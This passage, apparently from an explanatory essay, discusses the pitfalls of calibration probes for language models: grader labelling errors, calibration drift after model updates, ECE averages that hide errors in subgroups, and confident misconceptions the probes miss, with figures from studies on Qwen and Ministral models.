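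The labels must also be correct. A human review of 199 gradable answers in the same study found one error by the automatic grader, which had accepted the wrong stadium. Such errors hardly matter when most answers are right, but they matter more on a benchmark like SimpleQA, where a grader that accepted 2 per cent of wrong answers would raise the measured accuracy from 6.6 to about 8.5 per cent. A probe trained on those labels would learn the grader's errors, and testing it with the same grader wouldn't reveal them.

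A probe is fitted to one version of one model, and an update can change the hidden states it depends on. A change in sampling can also affect its calibration. When Xi and colleagues applied probes fitted at a temperature of 0.6 to responses sampled at 1.5, Qwen's average ECE was about the same as with a newly fitted probe, but Ministral's was 0.100 instead of 0.054. Confidence directions may survive some updates, since Miao and Ungar found that directions from base models still shifted stated confidence in the assistant-trained versions. But the probabilities can drift even when a direction keeps its effect, so it would be sensible to check calibration on new labels after every update.

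Scores can also be badly wrong for some groups of questions even when the average error is low. If a probe gives 0.7 to every answer in two equally large groups, history and chemistry, and 90 per cent of the history answers and 50 per cent of the chemistry answers are right, the pooled ECE is 0. Measuring calibration separately for each subject would show an error of 0.2 in both.

Confident misconceptions are harder to find. Xi and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B multiple-choice questions from MMLU with the options in four different orders, and a probe trained on such questions had an ECE of 0.030 overall. On questions where the model usually chose the same wrong option in every order, only 4 per cent of its answers were right, but the probe's average score was 0.67. This doesn't contradict the low ECE, because a third of answers with a calibrated score of 0.67 should be wrong, and these questions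 were selected for their errors. But neither the probe nor repeated questioning would have revealed these errors to a user.
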